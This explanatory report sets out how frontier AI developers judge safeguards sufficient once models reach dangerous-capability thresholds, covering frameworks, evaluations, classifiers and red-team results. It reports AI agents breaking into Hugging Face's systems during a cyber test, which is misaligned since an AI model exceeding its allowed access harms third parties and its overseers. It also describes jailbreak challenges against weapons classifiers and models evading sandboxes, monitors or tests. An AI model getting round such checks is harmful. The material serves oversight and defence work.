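# How AI developers decide that safeguards are sufficient once a capability threshold is reached

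## What happens between a dangerous-capability finding and a decision to release?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of what these models learn could help people do great harm. For example, a model that can guide a student through a difficult laboratory procedure can also guide someone who wants to make a weapon. Most of the large developers have therefore published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for, what it will do when a model acquires one, and who decides. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm through a model less likely.

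A developer can still release a model that reaches a capability threshold, because its commitment is to have adequate safeguards in place before release. The process has seven steps. The developer describes how the model could lead to harm (the threat model), tests the model's abilities, decides whether it has reached a threshold, chooses the safeguards the threshold requires, tests those safeguards, judges whether they reduce the risk enough, and then releases the model or holds it back.

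Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The UK government backed the same idea in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described "responsible capability scaling" as setting thresholds and matching measures in advance and being ready to pause if the measures are missing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024, the year in which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had proposed the concept in 2023. All twelve policies contained safeguards for deployment, but only nine contained capability thresholds, and only nine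 stated conditions for halting a release. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice on the same subject. To meet both, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Late that year the company's leaders proposed that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each successive threshold, as People Matters reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

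### From threat model to finding

For an AI model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, a threat model states who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what help the AI would give. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the beta version, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The feared harm is that terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents become more likely and more frequent. To count, the AI's help must be meaningful compared with what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Specialists use the term uplift for how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm over what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

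OpenAI reserves the procedure for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, as in the novice case. A model reaches Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new agent. Critical requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to High in this field is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its standard for models that may help people with basic training obtain weapons of mass harm.

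Testers next run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do. They want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it, so at OpenAI they use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company intends to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), testers may also have to retrain it, since outsiders could. Most of the tests are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score will count as a warning. Slower "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies, check the automated tests' findings. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. No single score determines its decision, which OpenAI describes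 as a holistic judgment based on all the evidence.

### Why "cannot rule out" often stands in for "has reached"

A model that does badly on written questions about laboratory work could hardly guide a novice through the work itself, so the developer can rule out that it has reached the threshold. If the model answers like a specialist, the result is consistent with large uplift, but equally consistent with a novice who has excellent instructions and still fails at the bench. OpenAI acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. To establish that, researchers would have to watch novices attempt comparable but harmless work with and without the model. Such studies are expensive, and developers now release models often.

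Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. People keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a finished model, so OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model may later be able to do.

When tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, developers now proceed as if it has. OpenAI acknowledges doing this without direct evidence of a crossing. By December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short notice for Bloomberg Government. It later took the same approach to the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in a model called Astra, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security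 rules. On 1 September, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into a working attack, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

The precaution is sensible because the inconvenience of a needless safeguard is minor compared with the deaths a missing one could cause. But "cannot rule out" can describe a model just short of the threshold or one far beyond it, and safeguards strong enough for a borderline model may be too weak for a far more capable one.

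### The unprotected model and the protected one

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the company confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The finding and the release can be consistent because a threshold finding describes how dangerous a model is without safeguards, while the release decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when the safeguards work as tested.

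The same capability finding can mean very different amounts of help for a novice, depending on how the company releases the model. If the company offers it through a website where filters block weapons questions and staff investigate suspicious accounts, a novice may get almost no help. If the company publishes the weights, the novice may get all the help the model can give, because anyone with modest skill can retrain it to stop refusing and run it unmonitored. OpenAI accordingly lists the release of weights among the changes that can make an earlier safety report inapplicable.

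OpenAI at first used the same evaluations to measure a model's dangerous capabilities and to judge its safeguards. Under its beta framework, it ran them once on the model without protections and once with them, and allowed itself to deploy only if the second score was "medium" or lower. In 2025 it dropped this method, calling it "flawed". It did not explain the flaw, but one problem is that a model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses every test question gets the same score as a model that knows nothing. A clever rewording might still get the dangerous knowledge out of the first model. The evaluations also cannot measure the effect of banning accounts or checking customers' identities. OpenAI now commits to assessing each safeguard separately.

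### The kinds of safeguard and the two routes to harm

Developers draw on six main kinds of safeguard:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers are separate models that read prompts, outputs or the main model's internal activity and flag or block dangerous ones.
- Monitoring follows how people use the model over time, with automatic systems passing suspicious cases to human investigators.
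- Account enforcement shuts out users who break the rules and tries to stop them from returning under another name.
- Vetted access, often called trusted access, gives approved users a version with fewer restrictions and keeps it from everyone else.
- Security of the model weights keeps thieves from copying the model and running it without any of the other protections.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Attackers use jailbreaks against refusal training, for example, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain. Developers therefore talk about defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

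Which safeguards matter depends on how the harm would arise. OpenAI distinguishes between a malicious user, who gets the model's help with a harmful plan, and a misaligned model, which causes harm by acting on its own against its developer's intentions. A novice using a model to build a weapon is almost entirely a case of misuse, because the model supplies advice and a person has to do the work. For misuse, OpenAI would argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors would catch them before the harm grew too large, or that nobody with access would want to misuse the model.

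Cyberattacks are different because a model with access to a computer can carry one out itself. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vetting customers does not protect against this kind of break-in, since no customer was involved. A developer can instead argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows its instructions and human values, that overseers would stop it in time, or that its environment gives it no means of doing damage. After the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described monitors that read a model's activity during training and testing and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. OpenAI estimated that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. A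 misaligned model can do harm during testing, before any malicious customer has access to it, so developers need to consider whether safeguards are sufficient well before anyone proposes to sell the model.

### From tested safeguards to a decision

To choose safeguards for a planned release, OpenAI first lists the plausible ways the harm could occur. It assigns safeguards to each one, then decides how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. In the novice case, the company might hire red-teamers, who try to defeat the safeguards, and record how much effort they need to obtain forbidden help. It might also measure what share of dangerous conversations the classifiers catch, or how long staff take to block a newly discovered jailbreak. Because the list includes only known and plausible routes, this process doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

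The results go into a safeguards report, in which a developer describes its safeguards and argues that they are adequate. OpenAI wants the report to cover the routes to harm and the safeguards for each, the evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the residual risk, and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and makes the sufficiency judgment, deciding whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The group also considers the marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what already exists. This baseline includes rival models already on the market, whereas the novice threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021.

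An acceptance criterion is a stated pass mark that safeguards or residual risk must meet. OpenAI's overall criterion in its Preparedness Framework is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no figure for the residual risk the company would tolerate or for the levels individual safeguards must reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 text as clearer than the beta about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but objects that it doesn't specify a level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair as far as the framework's wording goes, because two careful reviewers could agree on every number in a safeguards report and still disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small.

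Other industries ask for a stricter kind of argument called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In practice, each claim in a safety case needs its own evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

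At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decision within the group. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse a decision, but OpenAI's framework does not require its approval before launch.

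In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, leaving open which ones the group must see.

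## Which safeguards do the frameworks require once a threshold is reached?

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most in how much they specify before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI lists requirements for each threshold. Google DeepMind requires a review of the argument for release. Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to fixed safety levels, but since February 2026 it has relied mainly on published goals and risk reports.

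OpenAI's list is still the one in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" that framework to cover training as well as deployment, but no new version had appeared by mid-November. The company used the old thresholds when it classified Astra. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and extended it in April 2026.

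| Developer | Threshold | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Meet the High standard for security controls and for misuse safeguards | Security during development, misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | The same, and meet the High standard for safeguards against a misaligned model | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
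| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Meet the High standard for security controls | During development |
| OpenAI | Critical, in any of the three fields | Halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard, then reduce the risk sufficiently | During development, whether or not it plans a release |
| Anthropic | Automation of AI research; novel biological and chemical weapons | Account for the risk in a Risk Report and pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Repeatedly, across all deployed models |
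| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Pass a safety case review | Before external launch, and before large-scale internal use at the AI-research levels |
| Google DeepMind | Below a critical capability level | Apply safety and security measures | Throughout ordinary development |

### OpenAI's requirements, field by field

When a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have strong security during development and strong misuse safeguards before anyone outside the company gets access. The difference in timing makes sense because the threshold concerns novices, not the company's own staff, so misuse filters aren't needed until release. Security is needed earlier because a thief who copies the weights can remove the filters.

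A model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires the same two protections at this level. It also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, because a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

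The framework does not define "large-scale", and it is unclear whether a capability test counts as a deployment. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. OpenAI acknowledged the next month that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and its frontier training runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguards OpenAI lists at High are security controls. It treats the threshold as a warning that it must already have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security needed for the Critical threshold, but it sets no measure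 of that progress.

OpenAI may widen these duties. It is still studying long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and plans to respond by requiring a safeguards report on misalignment for any model at High or Critical in any of the three fields. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to address how a model that reached High in biology might itself behave, as well as how people might misuse it.

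In all three fields, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can then end, but the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues.

The rule doesn't define "further development", which could mean only the training that would make a model stronger, or all testing and internal use as well. Stopping only the training would be much less burdensome. The April 2025 text also contains no standard for Critical capability. OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

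### What the High standard consists of

OpenAI's High standard for security is fairly concrete and commits the company to practices including several layers of defence, access limited to those whose jobs need it, multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock and regular independent audits. For misuse, the company gives only examples of safeguards and warns that they are not a definitive list. It must establish that each plausible known route to severe harm is sufficiently covered by at least one of three claims.

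The first, robustness, is the claim that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI would support it by training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, and training against known jailbreaks. Besides recording how much effort red-teamers need, the company could test robustness by counting the jailbreaks found after earlier releases or by paying outsiders to find new ones.

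Relying on usage monitoring means accepting that the model will give some users harmful help. OpenAI then has to argue that automated systems and human investigators will stop those users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The relevant evidence includes the monitors' catch rate, how many harmless requests they flag by mistake, how quickly staff respond, and how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection. The claim is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for weapons, because a hacking campaign builds up over many sessions and each gives the monitors another chance to catch it. A novice who already has usable weapons instructions can close the account and continue without the model.

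Trust-based access is the claim that the people given access to the model will not use it to cause severe harm. To support this claim, OpenAI could check users' identities, make it hard for banned users to return, and expand access in stages while monitoring for abuse.

One claim can be enough for a given route to harm. In principle, OpenAI could release a model that answers dangerous questions freely if it could show that everyone with access was trustworthy. Developers rarely have such strong evidence about a large group of customers, so they have to rely mostly on robustness and monitoring for a wide release.

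*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right test at any dangerous level. The wording supports the objection, since High and Critical share the same phrase and the stated difference between them is when the safeguards must be in place. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to the risk associated with each threshold, so a greater danger automatically demands stronger safeguards. That reading is reasonable, but outsiders still can't tell from it how much stronger the safeguards should be.

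### What a safeguards report must contain

OpenAI sets out the argument in its safeguards report, which covers the routes to harm, the safeguards and security controls matched to them, the evidence that these measures work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations. The assessment of residual risk has no prescribed form, so it could be a probability, a comparison with earlier models, or a paragraph of expert opinion.

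OpenAI requires a new safeguards report only when a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses. The company expects most releases to need few new safeguards or tests. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but because one report can support several later models, someone has to notice when it no longer covers a new one. For models above High, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards, though it may shorten or redact this information.

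OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for Californian and European law, also requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until further measures bring it down.

The legal document also covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. But OpenAI has not lowered the capability it associates with serious danger, since the legal document's two upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

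### OpenAI's additions since August 2026

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has adopted requirements that do not appear in either framework. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. When the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

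By November OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI explained that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends). As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

These rules are more specific than the Preparedness Framework's High standard for misalignment, and they apply earlier. But OpenAI has set them out in blog posts. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation. This process doesn't cover a practice described in a blog post until OpenAI writes it into the framework.

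### Anthropic before February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, matched each level of capability to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks acceptable.

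ASL-3 had a security standard for protecting the model weights and a deployment standard for addressing misuse. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for meeting the deployment standard, preserved in its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair of newly found jailbreaks. Anthropic called the plan non-binding. The policy judged a deployment against seven criteria, so Anthropic could choose other ways to meet them.

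In March 2025 Anthropic clarified which abilities would call for more than ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its AI research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. If a model crossed the entry-level research threshold, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

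The fixed levels gave outsiders a definite standard to hold Anthropic to, but the company could still change them. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled people who already work at the company. The footnote had previously excluded only those compromised by a state.

The levels also depended on a clear finding that a model had crossed a threshold, and those findings became harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, but said that the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report would therefore be required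 whether or not Anthropic could determine that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's version 3

Version 3.0 extended that approach to the whole policy two weeks later. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the entire industry. The company's own commitments cover a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed safety goals, Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and rules on governance. The AI Safety Levels remain in an appendix of notes, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4 keeps this structure.

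Separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry allows Anthropic to describe the protections that a very dangerous model would need without promising to supply them alone. A good argument for this is that one company may be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, for example, and a frank statement of what the whole industry would have to do is worth more than a promise the company can't keep. However, the recommendations bind nobody, because rivals have not agreed to them and Anthropic has committed itself only to its own list.

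Anthropic's policy still has capability thresholds. In version 3.1, the company clarified that its AI research threshold refers to AI doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company also stated more clearly that it can pause development even when the policy does not require it. The older policy had required a pause.

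Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records further changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also illustrates what Anthropic now has to produce. Its argument about the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. For widespread, undetected misalignment, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

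A Risk Report explains much more of the company's reasoning than a statement that "ASL-3 is in place." But readers have to evaluate the report's whole argument, whereas a fixed level lets them check whether the company has installed the protections it promised. Version 3 provides for outside reviewers who could help with that evaluation. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

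### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no measures against it. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. In September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

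When a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google DeepMind conducts a safety case review before launching it externally. The review must show in detail how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The 2025 version extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI-research levels, because a model that speeds up research can do damage without being released to customers. The company also explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

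Those AI-research levels concern models that could accelerate research to a potentially destabilizing degree, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to its High level. At Critical, OpenAI must stop work until it has specified a standard, whereas Google DeepMind can continue if it makes a convincing case to its own reviewers.

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in certain domains to version 3.1 of its framework. (OpenAI's similarly named "tracked categories" are whole fields, such as cybersecurity.) Google DeepMind already applied safety and security measures before a model reached a critical level, and the new levels presumably help it follow a model's progress in that range. Its measures are meant to be proportionate to the severity of the risk, with the most rigorous reserved for the critical levels, so a model at a tracked level should face lighter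 requirements before release than a model at a critical one.

### Measures, targets and processes

Each requirement in these frameworks names a measure the developer must take, sets a target it must reach, or prescribes a process it must follow.

Named measures are the easiest to check. Whether OpenAI requires multi-factor authentication for access to its models, or monitors every use of Astra with tools, has a yes-or-no answer. It is harder to tell whether a measure works well enough. A monitor that misses half of all dangerous actions still satisfies a rule that only requires a monitor. Someone also has to decide which attackers the measure should withstand, as Anthropic did when it removed sophisticated insiders from those its security standard covers.

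Targets range from precise to very loose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of the more precise ones. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined ability of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic said it had moderate confidence of succeeding. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October.

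Even this target leaves two things to judgment. Anthropic itself judged, in its own report, that the system had matched the bounty hunters. It is also a judgment whether matching them is enough to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, which was the larger purpose, because those teams may be much better than bounty hunters. A precise target can also be easy to meet. Another Roadmap goal was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic met it by launching them, before anyone could know whether they would reduce any risk. Other requirements use vague terms such as "sufficiently minimize" and "manageable", and the developer decides what these mean at about the same time as it decides whether it has met them.

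It is usually easy to tell whether a developer completed a required process, such as a safeguards report, safety case review or Risk Report, but much harder to tell whether it did so well. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anyone with the dates could have spotted the delay, but spotting the missing techniques took expertise and access to the tests. The company considered both lapses to pose minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

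OpenAI has specified in advance most of the security measures for a model with High cyber capability, as well as the steps of the review. But release depends on the least specific requirement, that the safeguards against misuse be sufficient, so following the process correctly does not determine whether the model is released.

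## How did Anthropic argue that its weapons safeguards were enough?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explains why it believed the safeguards met that standard. The report remains the most complete argument of its kind that a developer has published for a single release.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. A companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model on tests related to the ASL-3 threshold, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of lifting them later.

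### What Anthropic had to show

The standard required measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities and set seven criteria for this target.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the threats and the attackers' routes well enough | Work with outside biosecurity experts (details internal) |
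| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch misuse that gets past the one before | Refusal training, classifiers, and several ways of learning about jailbreaks |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to keep getting information that greatly increases their ability to do harm | A public challenge, an earlier invited study, tests of the classifiers due for release |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and repairs weaknesses before they meaningfully help an attacker | Retraining experiments and a response plan |
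| Monitoring | It has named in advance the evidence that would show the risk is within the accepted range | A list of things to watch, with a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Other controls give equivalent assurance for people with fewer restrictions | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The model meets the same criteria on a partner's systems | Internal documentation |

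Outsiders can't check the first and last criteria, because Anthropic kept the evidence private. Withholding the threat models makes sense, since a detailed account of the most promising routes to a weapon would help people trying to build one. The argument is weaker on monitoring. Anthropic listed what it would watch, including public jailbreaks and leaked login credentials, but did not say how bad any of these would have to get before it concluded that the safeguards were no longer enough. It promised to take corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that could materially weaken the argument.

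The word "robust" is vague, so Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their path. It counted only the harm AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools available in 2023.

Anthropic set no numerical target because it saw no solid statistics from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage. Nobody had established empirically how much AI would help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic also noted that when it wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it said the standard was meant to end that situation.

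The company acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection against every route to harm or safeguards that never fail, but it rejected both readings. The policy provides for repairing jailbreaks, which would be pointless if it required perfect defences, and it describes risk governance as "proportional" and "iterative". These points rule out the extreme readings, but a standard could require more than "significant obstacles" without requiring perfection. Anthropic could, for example, have set a maximum time that a dangerous jailbreak may stay open, even without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

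### Why sustained help matters

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It reached this view after consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The processes involved demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have at least one step where people get stuck, so a novice would return to the model repeatedly as new problems arose.

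This assumption determines which jailbreaks the safeguards have to stop. A jailbreak that extracts one fact is of little use to someone who needs guidance through a whole project. The dangerous kind, which Anthropic called a highly effective universal jailbreak, works throughout such a project and keeps the model's answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic stated that the ASL-3 measures did not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

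### The layers of protection

Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. Under ASL-3 it added Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues had developed at the company (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to permit and which to block. The developers train the classifiers on many examples of both kinds, written by a model without refusal training. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

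Rules written in plain language are easy to revise when the threat changes, but a classifier covers only what its rules describe. When Opus 4 launched, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the standard also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The other layers mostly help the company discover and repair failures:

- Slower classifiers review conversations afterwards, when they have more time and computing power.
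- A bug bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks.
- Outside firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
- Staff adjust the classifiers when they learn of a new weakness, which the company expected to take one to ten days in many cases. Attacks that expose a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

Anthropic also exempted some vetted users from the classifiers.

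### What the tests found

The main evidence came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get past classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared the answers they obtained with those of an unprotected model. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with a mean of about 50.

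The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect. The grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice working alone has no such help and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. But the four successes were all working universal jailbreaks, and a single person could publish one. Fifty hours is also not much time for a patient group that includes somebody with the right skills.

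Anthropic argued that even a successful jailbreak damages the model's answers. On seven of the eight questions, the successful attackers' answers scored about 59% to 75% as high as the unprotected model's. On the eighth, the attackers' answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic described the unprotected scores as consistently much higher. The company acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the gap may partly reflect when they stopped trying to improve their answers.

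A small trial gave better evidence that jailbreaking can make a model less useful. Anthropic gave 24 people with a science or engineering background, but no training in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and a jailbreak prepared by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both of the others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the one with only the internet, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

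In an earlier study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone.

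None of these people attacked the classifiers that Anthropic was about to release. The safeguards report acknowledges that the Opus 4 classifiers might be easier to defeat than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. The challenge also did not cover biology, the only field in which the new classifiers operated at first.

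Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the release versions, which blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a virology benchmark called VCT. Both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, so a well-targeted classifier should let many of their questions through. The classifiers blocked everything in the company's own trial of attack planning. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The new classifiers handle old attacks better, but an attacker who studied the new system would look for different ones. The bounty and other red-teaming had already found several working jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had effective remedies for all of them.

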